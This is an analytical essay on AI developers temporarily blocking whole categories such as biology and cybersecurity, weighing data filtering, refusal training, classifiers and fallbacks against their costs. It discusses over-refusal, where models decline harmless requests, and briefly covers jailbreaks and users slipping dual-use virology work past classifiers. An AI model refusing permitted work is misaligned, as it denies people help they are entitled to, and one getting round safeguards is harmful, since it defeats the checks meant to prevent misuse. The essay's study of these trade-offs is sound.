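# Switching off whole categories of AI behaviour as a temporary safety measure, and what it costs

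## What it means to switch off a category of behaviour

Companies that offer large AI models to the public limit what they will do. Most of these limits are narrow. For example, a chatbot will explain how a vaccine works but decline to help make a virus spread more easily. Now and then a developer blocks a whole subject, including harmless questions, because it cannot yet separate the dangerous requests from the rest. Developers usually describe such a block as temporary. The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which the US company Anthropic released in June 2026 "with almost all biology queries blocked" (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

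Blanket suppression means blocking a whole category of requests or outputs, including those the developer knows to be harmless. Blanket suppression of biology would block even a question about what a high reading on a blood test means. Fable 5's first safeguards often caught questions of this kind. Selective restriction means blocking only the requests in a category that the developer judges harmful. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the July 2026 announcement of a cheaper model, describes rules of this kind for cybersecurity. Opus 5 may look for weaknesses in a program's source code, but its safeguards block the scanning of compiled programs, trial attacks on computer systems ("penetration testing") and the writing of code that exploits a weakness.

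Selective and blanket limits differ in degree, because whether a limit counts as broad depends on how finely one draws the category. Penetration testing is an ordinary profession, for example, and a rule that is selective about cybersecurity may cover everything the people in that profession do.

A block is interim if the developer has said it intends to narrow it, whether or not it gives a date or a test for doing so. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the biology block would apply "for the time being" and that it hoped to narrow it as soon as possible, but gave neither a date nor a test. Two months earlier, it had set something closer to a test when it withheld a related model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public until it had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse reliably. Anthropic itself would judge when the safeguards were strong enough. Developers can easily renew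 statements that have no date or test. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its safeguards might affect legitimate security work "while we calibrate our policies and classifiers". OpenAI's current *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers the much later GPT-6 Cyber, still describes the systems as "being calibrated".

### Four places to switch a category off

A developer can leave material out of the training data, train the model to decline, put a filter around the model, or withdraw the product. The deeper the change goes into the model, the longer it generally takes to undo.

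A language model can produce little about a subject that is missing from its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by filtering out text bearing on biological weapons. The researchers used a language model to draw up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents, then searched the training data for documents containing two or more of those terms. Their stricter version removed every match, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. A milder version passed the final-stage matches to a second, trained filter and removed only 4.96%, so nearly half of what the keyword list discarded in that stage was text the second filter would have kept. The researchers deliberately erred towards removing too much. Their filtered models did much worse on the target knowledge and showed no loss on unrelated subjects.

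A category can be targeted more precisely by filtering smaller pieces of training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. They tried to erase medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology. Their largest models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than before on biology, and no worse on other subjects. The loss in biology matters little to most users but more to biologists, whose legitimate work is often closely related to medicine.

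Leaving practice out of training is less dependable than leaving out knowledge. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model still became much better at them as its general ability rose. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, at spotting weaknesses in software, but far behind it at exploiting them.

To restore a missing subject, the developer has to train the model further on the material that was left out. This is cheap for small specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses, then restored the lost performance by further training. The computing cost about 80 dollars even for their largest model. An outsider who holds the model's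 files and the right data can remove the block just as cheaply. A quicker but partial remedy is to supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied this way, and they suggest that a company could open a database of sensitive material to trusted users only.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to avoid the retraining. During training, they steer knowledge of each sensitive subject into its own small module of the network. The model keeps its ability in that subject while the module is in place and loses most of it when the module is removed, so one model can serve different users with different abilities. They tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and tested how the method scales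 in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

In **refusal training**, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes the two usual steps. Trainers first show the model sample prompts with ideal answers. Then people, or other models, rank pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer. If the preferred answer to a question about nerve agents is a refusal, the model learns to decline such questions.

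In refusal training, the developer defines the boundary only through examples, and the model may generalise them too widely. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse consumer health questions and to answer ordinary instructions. One model, whose original training data had whole medical documents removed, refused the ordinary instructions almost as often as the health questions. This is an extreme form of over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests. The models were small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often today's commercial models over-refuse. OpenAI tries to soften the choice between answering and declining with safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give the safe part of an answer. Undoing refusal training takes another round of training and a new version of the model, but the model doesn't need new knowledge because, as Roland and colleagues point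 out, methods that restrict a model's outputs leave the underlying ability intact.

A **classifier** around the model is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and gives each exchange a score. The system blocks any exchange that scores above a chosen threshold. Checking every exchange carefully takes a lot of computation, so developers work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a very light detector checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier. This design adds 3.5% to the computation required, compared with 150% for an earlier version that ran a full classifier on everything, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 has a similar two-step arrangement, with a first detector that reads the model's internal activity.

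A classifier is easier to adjust than the model it guards. A developer can change the classifier's threshold in a setting. Changing what it detects takes longer. To narrow the biology block, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's written rules, consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier, work it said took place over "the past several weeks". That is a long wait for users, but Anthropic did not have to change Fable 5 itself. A developer that plans to narrow a block later therefore has good reason to use a classifier.

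The bluntest measure is to withdraw a product feature or a whole model. This takes effect at once and can be reversed at once, but it affects every request, and sometimes users it was not aimed at. In June 2026 a US government order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June, but Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. OpenAI's rules create a smaller version of the same problem. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a set level, OpenAI may cut off a whole business unless the business labels its individual users, in which case only the user concerned may lose access.

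### What the user sees

When a safeguard stops a request, the user may get a refusal or a fallback, which is an answer from a less capable model. Fable 5 first fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and since July 2026 its blocked biology requests have gone to Opus 5. Anthropic argues that a fallback is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is surely right for a question about a blood test, which the weaker model can answer well, but a fallback helps much less with research that only Fable 5 can do. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes a third outcome, in which the answer pauses for an extra check and then either continues or does not appear.

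Blocking can also be visible or hidden. Fable 5 told users when a biology request triggered a fallback, but not when safeguards limited its help with building advanced AI models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, drew attention to a passage in the model's 319-page safety document saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the prompt or the model's inner workings. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected, and within two days of the launch the company apologised and promised a visible fallback, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. OpenAI had faced the same issue with GPT-5.3-Codex. A forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes its plan to notify users when its checks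 were rerouting them.

Telling users that something has been blocked is courteous, and it also lets them report mistaken blocks and lets outsiders count them. A notice that gives no reason only partly solves the problem. When Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise published articles about the use of AI in the war in Gaza, El Touny got the words "blocked content" and had to press for an explanation.

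### Two kinds of error

A safeguard can fail by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). The invented figures below show what happens to 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests when a classifier scores each one from 0 to 1.

| Classifier and threshold | Harmful requests let through (false negatives) | Harmless requests blocked (false positives) |
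|---|---|---|
| First classifier, blocks at 0.8 and above | 30 | 100 |
| First classifier, blocks at 0.2 and above | 5 | 2,000 |
| Better classifier, blocks at 0.5 and above | 4 | 500 |

Lowering the first classifier's threshold blocks 25 more harmful requests but also blocks 1,900 more harmless ones. The better classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds than the first one does at its low threshold. Because harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that a cautious setting blocks are harmless. In the second row, about 21 harmless requests are blocked for every harmful one.

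Real systems show the same trade-off. *CT0* (2026) reports tests of a fast screening model on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all worded to confuse safeguards. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the share of harmful requests caught from 88.9% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 6.7% to 16.2%. A slower, stronger classifier, tested on a smaller sample, caught 96.7% of harmful requests and blocked 14.8% of harmless ones. Both results are better, but with only 210 harmless requests, the difference in harmless requests blocked is about three.

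Developers sometimes choose to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls these blocked requests the safety margin, and says it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It defines a false positive as a block on material outside the classifier's intended scope. If that scope includes all of virology, blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless question is not a false positive by Anthropic's definition, but it is counted as one here because the question was harmless.

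Dual use also limits better classifiers, because the same knowledge can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so the wording of a request may not reveal its purpose. How much a false negative matters depends on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give. Users cause some false negatives deliberately through jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A jailbreak may unlock a single behaviour or, if it is "universal", a whole class of them.

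A developer can restrict a dual-use subject in one of three ways. It can block the subject broadly at first and narrow the block as its classifiers improve. It can set precise limits from the start and leave the rest of the subject open. Or it can restrict by user, through trusted access, which lifts some blocks for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. The choice depends on four disputed questions: how much legitimate use a category ban blocks, who bears that loss, whether a broad ban is harder to get around than a narrow one, and whether developers lift the bans they call temporary.

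## The case for blocking broadly first and narrowing later

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, most questions about biology or chemistry went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Launch-day coverage made the block sound narrower than it was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that "certain" biology and chemistry requests were handed off, but Anthropic wrote "most" in its own post. In August Anthropic said the block had covered "almost all" such requests and that this had been intentional.

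Anthropic already had a narrower block and chose to stop relying on it alone. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had safeguards that Anthropic described as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By June 2026, Anthropic was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons questions was enough because, according to the launch post, well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky biological research and models had become better at real scientific work.

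Those reasons concern a different attacker. Anthropic had aimed the older safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, which a developer can list in a way it can't list what a trained team might invent. Most of such a team's requests look like ordinary research, so a filter meant to stop the team has to block a good deal of ordinary research too.

Anthropic says the alternative was to hold back the whole model for "weeks or months" until its safeguards were better. Compared with that delay, the block is easy to defend, because programmers got Fable 5 in June and biologists kept Opus 4.8, which they would have had anyway. But if the real alternative was to release Fable 5 with the old narrow filter, biologists lost access to Anthropic's best public model, and the company has to show that the wider block prevented enough harm to make up for that loss.

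The argument for blocking broadly starts from the unequal harm of two possible mistakes. Blocking a harmless request sends a student to a weaker model, while allowing a dangerous one could, at worst, contribute to an epidemic. Because so much of biology is dual use, the wording of a request often doesn't show whether it is harmless or dangerous.

No one knows exactly where the danger begins. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety document published with them, Anthropic concludes that the underlying model falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". A company that is unsure where the danger begins has a reason to leave a large safety margin. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered a fallback "sometimes comically" broad,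 which is about what one would expect from a large margin.

### Weighing a miss against a wrong block

A simple rule captures the argument. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, *harm* the expected damage from answering it if it is, and *cost* what a harmless user loses through a wrong block. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × harm > (1 − p) × cost

Suppose, for illustration, that a miss does 100,000 times as much harm as a wrong block. Blocking a request then does less expected harm than allowing it whenever the chance that it is harmful is above about 1 in 100,000. The developer should block even a request that is 99.9% certain to be harmless, because the remaining 0.1% chance of harm is 100 times that threshold.

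We can use the same rule to compare two filters, again with invented figures. Suppose 10 out of 1,000,000 biology requests are malicious. The narrow filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, while the broad filter catches 99% and blocks 60%.

| | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests stopped (of 10) | 9 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
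| Harmless requests blocked (of 999,990) | about 10,000 | about 600,000 | about 590,000 |

The broad filter stops 0.9 more malicious requests than the narrow one and wrongly blocks about 590,000 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if a miss does at least 590,000 ÷ 0.9, or about 655,500, times as much harm as a wrong block. The narrow filter is better than no filter once a miss does about 1,100 times as much harm as a wrong block. The narrow filter would have caught most of the malicious requests the broad one stops, so only the extra 0.9 should count in the broad filter's favour. Comparing the broad filter with no filter counts all of them, which lowers the required ratio to about 60,600.

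A ratio of 655,500 is far too high for most kinds of misuse, such as phishing emails, but not obviously too high for a pandemic. If a wrong block costs the user one dollar, a missed request has to cause about $655,500 of expected damage to justify that ratio. A missed virology request would meet that figure if it had about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of causing a pandemic that did a trillion dollars of damage, so a policy with this ratio can be reasonable for virology.

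The same feature makes the argument hard to check. Once the harm is in the trillions, a small change in a guessed probability changes the answer, so a developer can justify almost any block. The result is just as sensitive to the number of malicious requests. If one request in the million were malicious instead of ten, the required ratio would rise to about 6.6 million.

One of Anthropic's mistakes gives a rare hint about that number. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's biology classifiers did not run on its contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a Claude model to search what they wrote, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's teams or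 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The rate among Fable 5's users could be much higher, because contractors paid to do set tasks don't represent the general public and an automated search can miss a careful attacker. Even so, the episode suggests that p is very small. A broad block could still be justified, but the case for it has to rest almost entirely on the size of the harm.

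### What the fallback changes

With a fallback model, a user whose request is wrongly blocked loses only the difference in value between the two models' answers. If the weaker model's answer is worth 90% as much as Fable 5's, a wrong block does a tenth as much harm as a refusal. In the example above, a miss would then have to be as bad as about 65,500 refusals, instead of 655,500, to justify blocking.

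For some research, the difference between Fable 5 and its fallback, Opus 4.8, may be small. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* describes how Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with outside companies helping to test the designs in the lab. Mythos Preview, the predecessor of the model behind Fable 5, had a hit rate of 26.7%, and Opus 4.8 had 22.6%. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reported that Opus 4.8 succeeded on one target where Mythos Preview failed, a protein that common anti-inflammatory drugs block. A protein designer who fell back to Opus 4.8 in June still had a capable tool.

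Attackers also get the fallback model, so the block prevents only the extra harm they could do with Fable 5 rather than Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at designing proteins, sending protein design requests to it does little to hinder either scientists or attackers. A developer can't assume the fallback is nearly as good when estimating the burden on legitimate users and much worse when estimating the harm prevented, unless the two estimates concern different tasks. Sometimes they do. For example, Opus 4.8 may explain a blood test as well as Fable 5 does and still be much worse at engineering a virus. In professional research, the helpful and harmful tasks are often the same, so a block that barely hinders researchers is likely to prevent little harm.

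According to the system card, the fallback is automatic in Anthropic's apps, but developers who build Fable 5 into their own software get a refusal unless they set up the fallback themselves. In the apps, a user who switches back to Fable 5 may trigger the same safeguard again because the original question is still in the conversation. Anthropic's help page suggests editing the message before retrying and warns that the weaker model has its own blocks.

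### How much harm there is to prevent

The case for a broad block depends on uplift, meaning how much Fable 5 helps an attacker beyond what other tools already offer. If the uplift is small, the block prevents little harm and is a mistake. Anthropic's launch post illustrated the danger with a test on adeno-associated viruses, harmless viruses whose outer shells doctors use to carry gene therapy into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied 1,000 modified shells with unpublished lab results, and the models had to estimate the probability that each shell would assemble correctly. Using reasoning alone, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

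The system card makes this result look less alarming. The specialised baseline was a basic application of a single protein model, ESM-2. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward beat it, so the headline result can't explain why Fable 5's biology requests should go to Opus 4.8, which also beat it. Mythos 5 did stand out in another version of the test, in which the models also received training data from a different type of the virus. This potentially misleading data made the weaker models perform worse, but not Mythos 5. Anthropic takes that as a sign of better scientific judgment. It calls the test as a whole "necessary but insufficient" evidence of an ability to predict how new viral shells will behave, and assembly is also the simplest property of the shell to predict.

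Stronger evidence comes from another exercise, in which six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of a fungus that attacks rice. Three were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on that fungus or on resistance to it, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

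Anthropic considers this its strongest single sign that the model could stand in for rare expertise. But there were only six teams and all of them had the model, so without a comparison group, the estimate of time saved rests on the graders' judgment. A separate chemistry trial had a comparison group but was tiny, with seven chemists using the model and three using only the internet. It found moderate uplift, and the attack plans looked plausible on paper but depended on untested physics.

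Anthropic's direct test of attack planning in biology gave mixed results. Five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but all five settled on the same class of agent, and every plan had critical gaps. The model tended to propose complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and it made errors that would have been catastrophic if nobody had caught them. Anthropic could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory. It concluded that the model probably speeds up well-funded expert teams and materially improves their chances, but does not replace most kinds of world-class expertise.

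In June, an anonymous biologist made the sceptical case in a guest post titled *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*. The biologist argues that Anthropic has never shown that access to frontier models enables mass murder more than other technologies do, and that outsiders can't inspect the tests it relies on. The biologist therefore lists apparent errors in BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that Anthropic did make available. One question asks which human organ a dataset came from, although its genes are from mice. The biologist did not check every question and says some of the criticisms may be wrong. Even if they are all right, they concern a test of data analysis, not the weapons evaluations. They are a reason to want those evaluations opened to outsiders, but they aren't evidence that frontier models add no danger beyond that of other technologies.

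The biologist's better argument is that progress in biology depends on slow physical experiments, which reasoning can't replace. Anthropic's trial supports this, since its teams got the least help with acquiring and producing an agent. The argument is strongest against the fear of a lone amateur, because a state laboratory already has the equipment and staff. But if experiments are the bottleneck, losing Fable 5 also harms honest biologists less, which is hard to reconcile with the post's claim that frontier models could save millions of lives.

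Attackers can also use tools other than general-purpose models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), published by the US security organisation NTI a month before Fable 5 appeared, found that purpose-built biology tools still outperformed large foundation models on specific tasks. An attacker who could use those tools well would therefore gain little from a foundation model. Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that Mythos 5 can operate the tools itself. In its drug design work, the model chose binding sites, ran protein design software and recovered from failures without human help, and it matched or beat skilled operators.

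Later findings have not settled the matter. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that can "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's August risk report found that its models may provide significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Unlike the biologist, who thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger, Zvi (2026) worries in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording may miss some of it, because it ignores every route to a weapon except replacing experts.

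On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but, "with some uncertainty", fell short of the threshold for novel ones. Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model probably falls short of that threshold. But they objected that the finding may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had reported no independent check of its chemical and biological results, although it had given outside testers a version of the model to test for other risks.

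The evidence suggests that AI would probably give trained teams significant help, but it doesn't show that anyone could turn that help into a working weapon. This is enough to justify caution at launch, when a mistake might have been irreversible and better filters were weeks away. It is a weaker reason for a lasting block, because the sceptics' main complaint is that outsiders can't check the evidence, and Anthropic could do something about that.

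A filter also can't prevent all the harm Anthropic worries about. Anthropic concedes in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biology abilities, for instance by stealing the model. It did not think such states were making this a priority. But it cites state programmes among the dangers that justify the broad block, which does nothing to prevent theft.

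### Research that could serve either purpose

A precise filter could eventually replace a broad one if a request revealed the sender's purpose. Anthropic's best evidence that requests often don't comes from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026. The report describes five cases of biological research by working scientists in, or connected to, regions where the company doesn't offer its services. The scientists used earlier Claude models and Opus 5, not Fable 5.

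In one case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Opus 5 write an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The project would identify genes that let the virus shut down part of the immune response, and confirm that deleting one of them makes the virus weaker in mice. Researchers need to know which genes these are whether they want to make the virus safer or more dangerous. The classifiers let the work through because it explicitly focused on weakening the virus, and Opus 5 finished the draft in about an hour.

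Another researcher built a collection of venom proteins and a system for optimising them. The stated goal was new painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also included starting points for paralysing agents. A third researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. The vagueness might be a sign of concealment or the programme's usual way of writing reports.

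The scientists had hidden their locations and worked around Anthropic's controls, which is suspicious, but people in blocked regions have to do that whatever their purpose. Anthropic explicitly does not claim they intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that the company withheld the scientists' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. Anthropic still couldn't tell what they intended after investigating whole accounts over weeks, and a classifier has only the current exchange to work with.

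Even researchers may not know that their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An honest answer from one of them about the purpose of their work would have misled any filter.

These cases are good evidence that intent is hard to read, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often it is bad, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases do not show that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent.

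They also expose a weakness in the fallback. Since July, Fable 5 has passed its blocked virology questions to Opus 5, the model that wrote the orthopoxvirus application. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Opus 5's own biology questions do not fall back to a weaker model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. Anthropic still treats Opus 5 as able to help people make known weapons. The block on Fable 5 would not have stopped this application, though Fable 5 might have written a better one.

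Anthropic's own conclusion counts against relying on broad blocks for long. It writes that where intent can't be determined, a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology is through programmes for trusted users. If that is right, Fable 5 blocked two kinds of request in June. A better classifier could release the harmless ones, which fell inside the safety margin because the classifier was crude, but not the dual-use research, where the same words can serve a beneficial or a harmful purpose.

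### The August narrowing

The 7 August update followed this division closely. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exemptions for harmless uses. After retraining the classifier, it checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful material and dual-use research while letting more harmless requests through.

In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and coursework with far fewer interruptions, and doctors and nurses could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised to fix this by giving vetted researchers access.

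The 85% is a share of all biology fallbacks, so it depends on who was asking. Everyday questions about health and school probably far outnumber questions about viral genetics. A developer could therefore remove most fallbacks without letting through any more requests from virologists, and that seems to be roughly what happened.

Anthropic fairly quickly kept its promise to narrow the block for ordinary users, though professional biologists were still waiting. The update came a little over eight weeks after launch, including the time the whole model was suspended in June. This fits Anthropic's estimate that a delay would have taken "weeks or months". If that estimate was honest, everyone who wanted Fable 5 for something other than biology got it about two months early, and people with everyday biology questions got it about when they would have anyway.

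Anthropic did not publish a false-negative rate for either version of the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the narrowing reduced safety. Using the invented figures from earlier, suppose the update cut wrong blocks by 85%, from 60% of harmless requests to 9%. That would prevent about 510,000 wrong blocks per million requests. If a miss does 655,500 times as much harm as a wrong block, the update is worthwhile as long as it lets through no more than about 0.8 extra malicious requests per million, so the share caught could fall from 99% to about 91%. If a miss does ten million times as much harm, the share caught must stay above about 98.5%. The phrase "generally trigger" is consistent with catching either 91% or 98.5% of malicious requests.

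A company might keep such a rate secret to avoid encouraging attackers. But in June Anthropic reported a test of its cybersecurity classifiers, in which Fable 5 complied with none of an outside tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when they used one of 30 known jailbreak techniques. Similar results for the June and August biology classifiers would show how much protection the wider block had added. If both caught nearly the same share of harmful requests, most of the blocks that Anthropic lifted in August had added no protection.

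## The case for precise limits from the start

In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT and relaxed its rules on what people could make with it. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), describing a move away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards narrower rules meant to stop people from coming to actual harm.

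Jang mainly argues that a company doesn't know enough to ban a category well. After each launch, OpenAI's staff discovered uses that none of them had imagined, and others that looked obvious in hindsight. She concluded that people who work at AI companies should not be "the arbiters" of what everyone else may create.

She also thinks companies overlook the jokes, lessons and inventions that a ban prevents, because nobody sees them, whereas a harmful image gets noticed. Some people call such losses "invisible graveyards", a phrase Jang finds too morbid. She and her colleagues often caught themselves asking whether anyone really needs better memes if the same memes could offend someone. Jang thinks the question is unfair, because it requires people to justify a small everyday pleasure against a hypothetical worst case. In terms of the rule that weighs a miss against a wrong block, this amounts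 to saying that developers give wrong blocks too little weight.

Her examples show what she means by precision. OpenAI did not want to decide which public figures were important enough to protect, so it gave anyone the model could depict the choice to opt out. The model had also refused to make a person in a picture heavier or make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that there was something offensive about being heavy or looking Asian. A complete ban on swastikas would have blocked history lessons along with propaganda, so OpenAI allowed some uses while it worked on better ways to detect the harmful ones.

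Jang made an exception for people under 18, and OpenAI chose the stronger protection whenever a decision involved them. So she accepts broad caution for some groups. Her post doesn't discuss weapons, and most of the harms it does discuss, such as offence or an unwanted portrait, are ones a company can learn about from complaints and correct.

Willison (2025), who linked to the post under the same title, welcomed the change for a different reason. When OpenAI was the only company with models worth using, he felt it was pushing San Francisco's cultural values on the whole world. Competition had since weakened that influence, but he was still glad to see the leading company relax its restrictions. His complaint is much stronger against bans based on taste than against bans meant to prevent harms that nearly everyone agrees about, such as epidemics.

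### Answering part of a question

Jang credited the looser rules partly to "more precise technical levers". Five months later OpenAI published such a method for text, called safe-completion training. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary refusal training is weak because the model has to guess what the user intends. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model refused the blunt request and fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise, although the answer would be equally dangerous in both cases.

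Yes-or-no refusals also force whoever writes the rules for a subject such as virology to either forbid the model to answer or risk it revealing a dangerous detail. Safe-completion training adds a middle option by judging the answer instead of the person asking.

The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers attach OpenAI's written policy to a sensitive prompt and ask a reasoning model to consult it before replying. The model must choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a brief reason and suggests alternatives. Another model removes unsafe examples. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and replies, without the policy attached, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory.

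In the second stage, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each one:

reward = h × s

Here *h* is how helpful the answer is and *s* is how well it complies with the safety policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering a safer way to reach the same goal. These invented scores show how the reward works for one dual-use request.

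| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General, with a minor lapse | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| General, within the policy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with a reason and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Because the two scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a seriously unsafe answer. Adding the scores instead would have given the dangerous answer almost as high a total as the bare refusal. OpenAI's earlier method rewarded the model for refusing when it should, so training didn't encourage it to find the part of the question it could safely answer.

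OpenAI had to rewrite its policy to match. The old test was whether a request sought instructions for wrongdoing, and the new one is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting and suggested ideas can all do that. A user may now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a guide to stealing a car. Stated intent still counts. If a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse even a question it would otherwise answer.

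### What the training achieved

The best-controlled test compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other trained on safe completions. The researchers used about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion version was safer and slightly more helpful. On harmless and malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe. A second test compared o3 with GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, and found GPT-5 safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the training.

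Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point on a four-point scale. This is the least important result, because a bare refusal scores 1, a reply with safety advice scores 2 and one with suitable alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore raise its score by refusing more informatively. The small gain on dual-use prompts is a better guide to what legitimate users would notice.

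The results for biology are more encouraging. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. GPT-5's failures were also milder than o3's, with 14.7% of its unsafe answers carrying moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

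OpenAI's policy shaped both the training and the automatic safety grades, so the researchers also asked people who hadn't seen the policy to judge the answers. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled test, they judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal version's. They found the safe-completion version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal version's more helpful 30%.

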